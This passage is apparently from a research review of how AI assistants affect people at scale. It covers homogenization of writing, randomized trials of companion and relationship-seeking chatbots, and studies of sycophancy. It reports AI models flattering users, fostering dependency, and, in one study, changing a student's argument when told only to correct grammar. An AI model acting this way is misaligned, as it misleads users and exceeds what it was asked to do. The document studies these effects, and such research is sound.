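Experiments have found that AI help makes people's writing more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models how this could develop over time as people keep writing with an assistant that may also learn from their text.

The model represents a style as the frequency of each linguistic feature. At each step, a writer moves part of the way toward a mixture of their own preferred style and the assistant's. If the assistant's style settles at q, a writer who prefers style r ends up at (1 − λ)r + λq, where λ measures conformity from 0 (the writer ignores the assistant) to 1 (the writer copies it completely).

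Suppose Ana likes to use contractions in 20% of the places where she could, and Ben in 60%. The assistant starts at 10%, and both writers have a conformity of 0.8. Their final styles depend on how the assistant learns.

| Assistant | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Shared and fixed | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Shared and retrained on both writers equally | 36% | 44% | 8 points |
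| Learns half from the user, half from both | 33% | 47% | 13 points |
| Learns only from the user | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

Retraining the shared assistant moves its style from 10% to 40%, the average of what Ana and Ben prefer, but leaves the two writers just as close together as before. This exact result holds only if they conform equally. When Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers who differed in conformity, retraining reduced variety further.

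Personalization preserves variety to the extent that the assistant learns from the user's own writing. If a share ρ of what it learns comes from that writing, the gap shrinks to (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) of its original size. In the simulations, an index of variety rose from 0.057 with no personal learning to 0.171 when each assistant learned only from its user. An assistant that remembered Ana's job but took its style from everyone would not help. Full personalization also has a drawback outside the model, because an assistant that learned opinions this way would mostly repeat users' views back to them.

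The model's biggest simplification is that preferred styles never change. If Ben came to prefer the style he kept reading, he would lose the preference that keeps him different from Ana, so the model would underestimate the loss of variety. The model also leaves out other influences on how people write, such as books and colleagues, and its parameters do not come from real data.

Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose how much to conform. Writers gain from matching the assistant's clear, familiar style, dislike abandoning their own, and value being different from one another. If these three motives have strengths of 3, 1 and 1, each writer moves two-thirds of the way to the assistant's style, although the group would be best off if everyone moved halfway. They move too far because each ignores how their own distinctiveness helps others stand out. Variety, measured by squared differences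 in style, is then 44% of what it would be if everyone moved halfway. Even a writer who never conforms loses some distinctiveness when the others do.

### Whether it is harm, and whose

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against one person, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these harms across everyone the system treats this way. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that all members of society share, in this case living in a society that treats people equally, and it affects even people the system never scans.

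By these definitions, the 300,000 additional cases of severe loneliness would be a collective harm if the setback was wrongful, even though nobody could identify them among the 1.44 million severely lonely users. A loss of variety in public writing would be closer to a societal harm. Smuha argues that legal systems built on individual complaints handle such cases badly. People may not know that an AI system has affected them, may find their own loss too small to pursue, or may accept the system because it benefits them, even though it harms others. Smuha recommends borrowing from environmental law, which lets members of the public challenge some decisions without proving personal injury.

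The EU's AI Act includes negative effects on "society as a whole" in its definition of systemic risk, but only for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems still fall outside EU rules. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and found that systemic risks tend to be cumulative and rarely have a single source. The review recorded the papers' claims without judging their plausibility.

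Many aggregate changes are neutral or good. If the assistant lowered everyone's loneliness score by one point instead of raising it, almost 245,000 fewer people would be severely lonely. Standard spelling reduced variety, but few readers would want that variety back. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, convergence is useful when nobody values standing out.

Some changes harm one group and help another. Kleinberg and Raghavan's measure of welfare counts only what the firms gain. Two people get jobs in every case, so when both firms miss the outstanding candidate, someone else gets the job that candidate would have had. Similarly, employers who can no longer tell cover letters apart have lost a useful signal. But if a polished letter used to show mainly that the applicant could afford a coach, applicants who couldn't afford one have gained.

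Li and colleagues' requirement to specify an adverse outcome therefore also applies to population-scale harm, and a critic must say who suffers the outcome and what baseline it is compared with. In the hiring example, a firm does worse when both firms use the algorithm than when both use evaluators, but better than when it is the only firm without the algorithm. Employers who rely on the same standardized test also make correlated decisions, so human practice is not always a varied baseline.

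As more people use an assistant, it becomes harder to find a baseline for measuring its effects. Rose observed that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only people's susceptibility would differ. Similarly, if everyone used the same assistant, comparing lonely users with contented ones would show who was susceptible, but not what effect the assistant had. Rose's solution was to compare populations with different exposure, or one population at different times. Researchers can also randomly assign people to use an assistant or go without, as long as some people still don't use one or will agree to stop.

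## Randomized trials of weeks of chatbot use

Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes people by randomly assigning some of them to use it and following everyone for several weeks. Random assignment spreads lonely and contented people about evenly across the groups, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. A longitudinal trial also measures the same people several times, which shows whether the difference grows.

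A simple version of the statistics looks like this:

outcome = a + bT + ct + d(T × t)

Here T is 1 for people who have the chatbot under study and 0 for the comparison group, and t is the number of weeks since the first measurement. The groups differ by b at the start. The comparison group's average outcome changes by c each week, perhaps because the novelty wears off or the season changes. The gap between the groups widens by d each week, so d is the evidence that the effect accumulates. Researchers usually also let the starting level and rate of change vary from person to person.

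Many trials report only the average difference between groups over the whole period, or the difference at the end. Either can show that the chatbot had an effect, but the effect may have appeared on the first day and never grown.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people with an addiction may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting also diverge when an AI model behaves like a friend.

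Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how friendly the model was. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies toward some trait. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

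They could then set a dose by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At the positive settings, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user. At the negative settings, it was cold and formal. The model kept behaving this way when simulated users asked it to change, whereas models given only written instructions often did as the users asked.

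In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomized the dose, the topic (emotional matters or UK policy), and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. A developer who compared the models after one conversation would have overestimated how much people preferred the relationship-seeking ones over a month.

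Participants came to want the chatbot more over the trial. Each week they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. This rating averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and faster at higher doses, so the trial did find a widening gap. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good.

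People's sense of being understood by the model and connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with the relationship-seeking models. In a good friendship, it is normal for attachment to grow and early excitement to wear off, but people do not usually feel less understood and connected as the friendship deepens.

People who had used a relationship-seeking model for the month also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. After a single session the difference was only 1.3 points, which could easily have been chance. This contrast is the trial's best evidence that repetition matters, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the month-long or the single-session study. The month-long group also answered right after its last conversation, while the single-session group answered about a month after its only one, so part of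 the contrast may reflect how recent the experience was.

The same caution applies to a final behavioral test, in which participants could finish immediately or take extra time, unpaid, to say goodbye to their chatbot. In the month-long study, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. Some of that may be ordinary politeness, and participants did not say goodbye more often overall to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones.

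Despite this attachment, the relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference over the month to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection), though they slightly improved people's mood after conversations. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session study suggests that talking about feelings did no direct harm and that talking about policy may have helped, though that comparison was not randomized either.

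Attachment and demand for companionship peaked at a dose of 0.5, below the highest dose, and people found the friendliest setting less appealing. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same trait and found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28. Scores rose over that period, toward the dose with the largest effects.

### One more person in every 23

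Averages can hide people who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress, and sorted participants by whether each line went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat rising wanting with falling liking as a sign of developing dependency. To express how much the relationship-seeking models added to it, they borrowed a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm. This is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected:

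number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking model showed the dependency profile, compared with 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding one. That difference of about 4.3 percentage points amounts to one additional person with the profile for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who had a relationship-seeking model and also discussed emotional matters, there was one additional case for every 11 people, compared with people for whom neither was true.

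If the same difference held among a million users, about 43,000 more of them would show the profile. "Harm" is a strong word for what the trial measured, though. Doctors normally use this statistic for events such as strokes, but here the outcome is a pattern in two lines, and the main classification ignores how steep they are. Wanting also rests on a single survey question. About a fifth of the people with a cold chatbot showed the profile too. Because the trial compared two kinds of chatbot, it doesn't show how many people would have become dependent without any chatbot. It also doesn't show whether anyone's dependence lasted.

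### Flattery and other people

Friendly models are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to affirm a user's views whether or not those views deserve it. When Kirk and colleagues increased the strength of their steering vector, scores on a sycophancy test also rose. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophancy affects people's other relationships.

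Ibrahim and colleagues gave GPT-4o three sets of instructions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version questioned the user's reasoning. The 1,364 US adults in the trial either talked to one of these versions twelve times over three weeks or had no assigned chatbot. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

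Every week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. Their preference for people over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues report this as a Cohen's d of 0.19, or about a fifth of the standard deviation between individuals.

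People who used the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real social contact (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with others. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points. Human company may therefore have come to seem worse by comparison. This explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction, because feeling understood was not randomly assigned.

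The trial gives good evidence that sycophancy affects people and weaker evidence that the effects accumulate. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, which suggests a large b and a small d. Only participants' feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew over the three weeks. It grew faster with the sycophantic version, even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

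In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people who had talked to the sycophantic version just once expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). A judge reading the transcript could not have known this, because the change was in what the user expected from someone else. So some hazards that session tests miss appear quickly, and testers could find them by also surveying users.

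Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on three of the trial's four primary outcomes: how well other people seemed to understand the participants, the participants' intellectual humility, and how favorably they rated themselves against the average person. The finding on satisfaction with social contact most needs confirmation in another trial, because that measure was exploratory, though Ibrahim and colleagues had registered it in advance.

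Users seem unlikely to avoid sycophancy on their own. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Their usual reasons were that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In records of real use, people have also tended to approve of conversations that undermined their judgment.

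### Minutes that people chose

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Usage time was not randomized, since participants chose how long to continue past the five-minute minimum.

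Fang and colleagues changed their paper's main message between versions. In the March 2025 abstract, they wrote that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, that this advantage shrank at high levels of use, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. In the revised abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In both versions, they report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

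The March analysis compared the groups while holding daily use constant, a weakness that may matter here because the type of chatbot affected daily use. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who uses text for six minutes a day may be unusually keen, while someone who uses the engaging voice that long is typical. Comparing them undoes some of the balance that random assignment created.

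Participants' average daily use ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. In both versions, Fang and colleagues found that those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, socialized less, depended more on the chatbot and had more trouble controlling their use, after adjusting for their starting levels.

Kirk and colleagues assigned the dose at random, but Fang and colleagues only observed it, so this may not be a dose effect like the one Kirk and colleagues found. A person whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and therefore talk to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month wouldn't account for this. Long conversations could instead cause loneliness, or both could be true.

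The trial's random assignment allows a rough check on whether longer use causes harm. If extra minutes were very harmful, people given the engaging voice should have done worse than people given text, since they talked about 40% longer. The revised abstract reports no such effect. The check is weak because the difference was under two minutes a day and a voice could have benefits that cancel the harm. A better trial would randomly assign some people to a five-minute limit and ask the others to talk for thirty minutes.

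The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing with other people fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### A companion or a crossword

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared chatbot use with another activity. The study randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

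The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. After one week and after two, people with the chatbot said they wanted company and support more than the other group did, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection at the start were more likely to attribute thoughts and feelings to Replika. Those who did so reported larger effects on their social lives, which they considered mostly positive. But scores on the separate social health scale showed no relationship with how much people humanized the chatbot. Researchers can't randomly assign a belief that Replika has feelings, so the result identifies people worth studying but doesn't show that the belief changes their lives.

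Two other results count against simple fears about companion chatbots. The 31 participants with the most loneliness, mental health problems and other signs of vulnerability reported no greater effects than the rest. A month of required use also evidently doesn't turn most people into habitual users. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of those who answered the follow-up survey had kept using Replika, while 62% had kept playing the word games.

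### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | People | Length | Random comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | More attachment, no change in emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral model | More willingness to ask AI for advice, less satisfaction with social contact |
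| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and type of topic | No significant effect |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |

The trials' results differ partly because they made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues tested a friendly chatbot against a cold one, and Fang and colleagues tested different ways of using ChatGPT. If two chatbots made people equally lonely, a trial that compared them would find no effect. Only the comparison with word games tests whether using a chatbot is worse than doing something else.

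That trial was also too small to detect modest effects. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, roughly the size Ibrahim and colleagues found, a trial needs about 390 people in each group. Guingrich and Graziano's result is good evidence against a large effect on the average person, but is compatible with the effects in the other trials.

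The clearest changes were in people's attitudes toward the chatbot: how attached they were to it, whether they would ask it for advice, and whether they wanted another one. Broad measures of well-being barely changed in any of the trials. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast after much less exposure. In its trial of 2,302 people in the UK, 75% of those who had one 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve.

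The four trials can't distinguish between two plausible explanations for this pattern. Attitudes toward a chatbot may change before the rest of a person's life does, in which case the trials ended too soon. Or people may adjust to chatbots without much consequence, as they do to most new products.

The effects are too small to notice in any one person. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a typical member of the sycophantic group would be about as satisfied with their social life as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. Small average effects can still matter across millions of users, but only if they last outside the trial.

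### Longer use and less use

Two trials from later in 2026 address some of these gaps. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some had a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, some had one that was given their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest had one with no personal information.

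People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and revealed more about themselves, but personalization made no difference to the closeness. Kirk and colleagues had likewise found that memory had little effect on most outcomes. Repeated use seems to have more effect than personalization, the feature that critics of AI companions often worry about. A tester could not have learned this by comparing versions with and without memory in single sessions.

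Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire answers. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the decline might have had another cause, such as five days of thinking about relationship problems. The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger, at least for asking experts, but nobody has yet explained that difference convincingly.

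The other trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reversed the usual design by taking AI away. It randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Most participants normally used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations.

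Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely (by about 0.10 standard deviations), saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their emotional state and general well-being did not improve. The difference in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Some participants explained that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking AI, although 42% of the written answers described little or no change.

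An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is the same size as the hypothetical one-point shift that added nearly 300,000 cases of severe loneliness. The real figure could be quite different, because the trial included only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to stop for two weeks for $40 a week. It excluded people who were unwilling to stop for that amount, in whom dependence would be easiest to see.

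The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to feel better. Also, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with only 74% of the one-day group, which stood to earn a much smaller bonus. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the trial would have overstated the benefit of stopping. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after correcting statistically for the dropouts, but they could correct only using what they had measured.

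An advantage of the trial is that it studies established users, whereas trials that hand out a chatbot cover only the first weeks of use. The design would work even if everyone already used AI, as everyone smokes in Rose's example. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. This is consistent with an effect that builds up over months but does not prove it, because people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

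Loneliness was still reduced two weeks after people could use AI again, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered. However, the benefit of a break could be larger or smaller than the harm that years of use had done, because a person who spends two weeks without AI may rediscover a habit of calling friends and keep it.

### Years, children and crises

Four weeks is short compared with how long people now use assistants. In the earlier toy calculation about trust in doctors, the total shift after 21 sessions, the length of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, would be 1.8, 3.8 or 4.2 points, depending on whether 90%, 99% or all of it carried over from each session to the next. A large trial might distinguish the 90% case from the other two, but those two would be hard to tell apart, even though they differ greatly after 200 sessions. Researchers can therefore use these trials to detect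 that a shift is accumulating well before they can predict how large it will become.

Longer studies have usually had to give up random assignment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being. More engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and this difference accounted for most of the link with lower well-being. This matches what Zhao and colleagues found when people stopped using AI. But the second survey measured engagement, social contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first, and almost two-thirds of the original sample was missing from it.

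Payment also changes what a trial can observe, because paid participants, like simulated users, do not come back purely by choice. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week. Those terms keep people talking after they would have lost interest, and may also lead people who would have talked late into the night to stop when the task is done. In the year-long survey, 108 of the 439 people who answered again had stopped using Character.AI.

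An assigned chatbot may be a fair substitute for one that people choose. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their view of the chatbot had moved closer to their view of their own companion. However, they might have brought habits from their earlier use of companions.

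The four main trials recruited adults. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues had a mean age near 40, and results from adults that age may not apply to a fourteen-year-old who is still learning how friendships work. About three-quarters of US teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. A trial of teenagers would need parents' consent and strong safeguards, and the families who agreed might be unusual.

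Randomized trials are even harder to run with people in crisis, because no ethics committee should let researchers assign a sycophantic chatbot to someone who is suicidal. Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a button to end the conversation and report harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about those participants, but a trial of 2,028 people would probably miss a rare disaster. If one user in 10,000 had a severe breakdown in a month, there would be an 82% chance that no participant had one. Reports of delusions and suicides after long chatbot use therefore do not contradict these trials, which measured how ordinary volunteers changed on average.

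## Experiments that compare the outputs of many users

A trial that compares averages can miss homogenization, the loss of variety across people's outputs. The cover letters, for example, all improve but become hard to tell apart. Experiments on homogenization therefore compare the outputs with one another.

In a typical experiment, some people work on a task with an AI model and others do the same task alone. Judges score each output for quality, and the researchers measure how much the outputs within each group differ from one another. One session per person is usually enough, because the researchers are looking for a pattern across people.

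### Measuring variety

Most of these studies use an embedding model, software that turns a text into a long list of numbers. One can picture the list as an arrow, with texts of similar meaning pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle θ between their arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance between the texts is 1 minus this similarity, and the variety of a group is the average distance over all pairs:

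variety = average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs of texts

Suppose three people each write a story, first alone and then with an assistant. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for this example.

| Writer | Quality alone | Direction alone | Quality with AI | Direction with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 5 out of 10 | 0° | 7 out of 10 | 15° |
| Dev | 6 out of 10 | 45° | 7 out of 10 | 45° |
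| Elif | 4 out of 10 | 90° | 7 out of 10 | 75° |

The pairwise distances between the stories written alone are 0.29, 0.29 and 1.00, an average of 0.53. With the assistant, they are 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50, an average of 0.26. Every story has improved, but the set has lost about half its variety. A judge who read the stories one at a time would record three improvements and miss that loss.

### From one story experiment to 19 studies

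*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early and much-cited experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI help.

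Readers rated stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from an AI 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful (meaning more suitable and publishable) than stories by writers without AI ideas. Most of the gains were among writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. But the stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also more similar to one another, even though the writers had composed them themselves.

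Doshi and Hauser report this increase as 10.7% with one idea and 8.9% with five, but these are percentages of the range of similarity scores among the unassisted stories, which was only 8.1 points on a 100-point scale. The actual increases were 0.87 and 0.72 points. No reader would notice a change that small in a pair of stories, and one experiment with GPT-4 could not show whether the change was typical.

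*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety among AI-assisted outputs, which publication bias did not explain. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores are normally distributed, the typical AI-assisted output is more similar to the rest of its group than about 63% of unassisted outputs are to the rest of theirs.

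The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem than when they could answer almost anything. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transportation as an example of the first type of task and listing uses for a paperclip as an example of the second. The pooled studies also provide tentative evidence that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, and that the loss of variety occurs outside the laboratory, but both findings rest on only a few studies.

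### How the loss grows with adoption

These experiments compare a group in which nobody has AI with one in which everybody can use it, but a real population is a mixture. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, derive what happens in between. If a share x of people use the assistant, then

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

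Here H is the average distance between two unassisted texts, A is the average distance between two assisted ones, and B is the average distance between an assisted and an unassisted text. Each weight is the probability that a randomly drawn pair is of that kind.

Suppose H is 0.50, A is 0.30 and B is 0.55. Variety is 0.50 with no users and rises slightly to 0.507 at 10% adoption, because the first users write differently from everyone else. It then falls to 0.475 at 50% adoption and 0.30 at 100%. A developer who measured variety during a small pilot could therefore conclude that the assistant increased it.

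Nguyen and colleagues estimated how variety changes as more people adopt an AI model, using stories and scientific hypotheses, with 50 texts for each task and way of working. One task asked for an explanation of why the stars were disappearing one by one. Human answers included aliens draining the stars' energy and an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the AI model's answers all involved some form of dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Variety generally fell as adoption rose, and it fell fastest when users copied the model's answer.

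Some curves peaked at partial adoption, mainly when the assistant drew on several models. However, Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing texts from separate groups. Real early adopters may differ from later ones, and people may start to imitate the AI-assisted writing they read, as in Thejaswi and colleagues' model of a shared writing assistant.

### What becomes more alike

A single variety score can hide which features of the writing have converged. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study of style that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The study analyzed more than 880,000 texts, from Reddit stories to political speeches, and had three older language models rewrite thousands of human texts. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50% but mostly preserved meaning,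 with similarity scores above 0.95 in 87% of cases.

Software that infers personal characteristics from writing was also six percentage points less accurate, on average, on the rewritten texts. Rewriting weakened the link between pronoun use and extraversion, for example, but not the link between negative words and neuroticism. A psychologist who uses language to assess patients loses information this way, but an applicant who doesn't want an employer's software to guess their age or personality may welcome the change.

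Other evidence suggests that AI help changes what people say as well as how they say it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 could use a language model however they liked. About half of those 55 had the model write much of the text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result.

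The trial randomized access to the model but not how heavily people used it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write their essays, which would explain some of the neutral essays.

A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments on each, and compared the students' own revisions with those of three AI models. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction. Even when a model was told only to correct grammar, it sometimes changed the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, and the model added that this was true only until the country could introduce them efficiently.

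This result and the finding that rewriting preserves meaning can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction. A few added words can soften a conclusion and leave the rest of the text almost unchanged, so the similarity score may stay high. The studies also used different models and instructions.

Outputs can become more alike in one respect while becoming more varied in another. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model improve 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. The variance in the essays' cohesion fell by 70% to 78%, while the range of perspectives grew. More uniform cohesion may just mean that fewer essays were badly organized. However, no students took part in the rewriting, and another language model scored the results.

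### Switching to another company's model

Competition between AI companies might not solve homogenization, because different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it, and two models from the same company gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

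These similarity scores need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lowest average that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

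Some homogeneity remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with two to three times as many of the original study's pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 more recent models and found that 80.5% of the answers still compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since ancient times, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive. They tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

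Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork, to 22 models and 102 people. Individual models did as well as people or better, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. This was still true when the comparison included only one model from each developer and accounted for differences in format. On these short tasks, at least, people who switched to a competitor's model would recover little of the lost variety.

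### Ways to restore variety

Developers can object that this loss of variety reflects how people currently use AI, and that better prompts, several assistants or personalization would reverse it. There is some evidence that better prompts help, and some that using several assistants does.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write two short essays alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both at once. The paired assistants had different roles. For an argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The researchers then extracted the main points from each essay and measured how similar they were across writers.

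| Help | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

Essays improved with either one or two assistants. Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none (p = 0.033), while the similarity with two assistants was almost the same as for people writing alone. This is encouraging, but the direct comparison between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065). Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced usable essays. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a second model from the effect of giving the assistants different roles. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, so some might turn one off.

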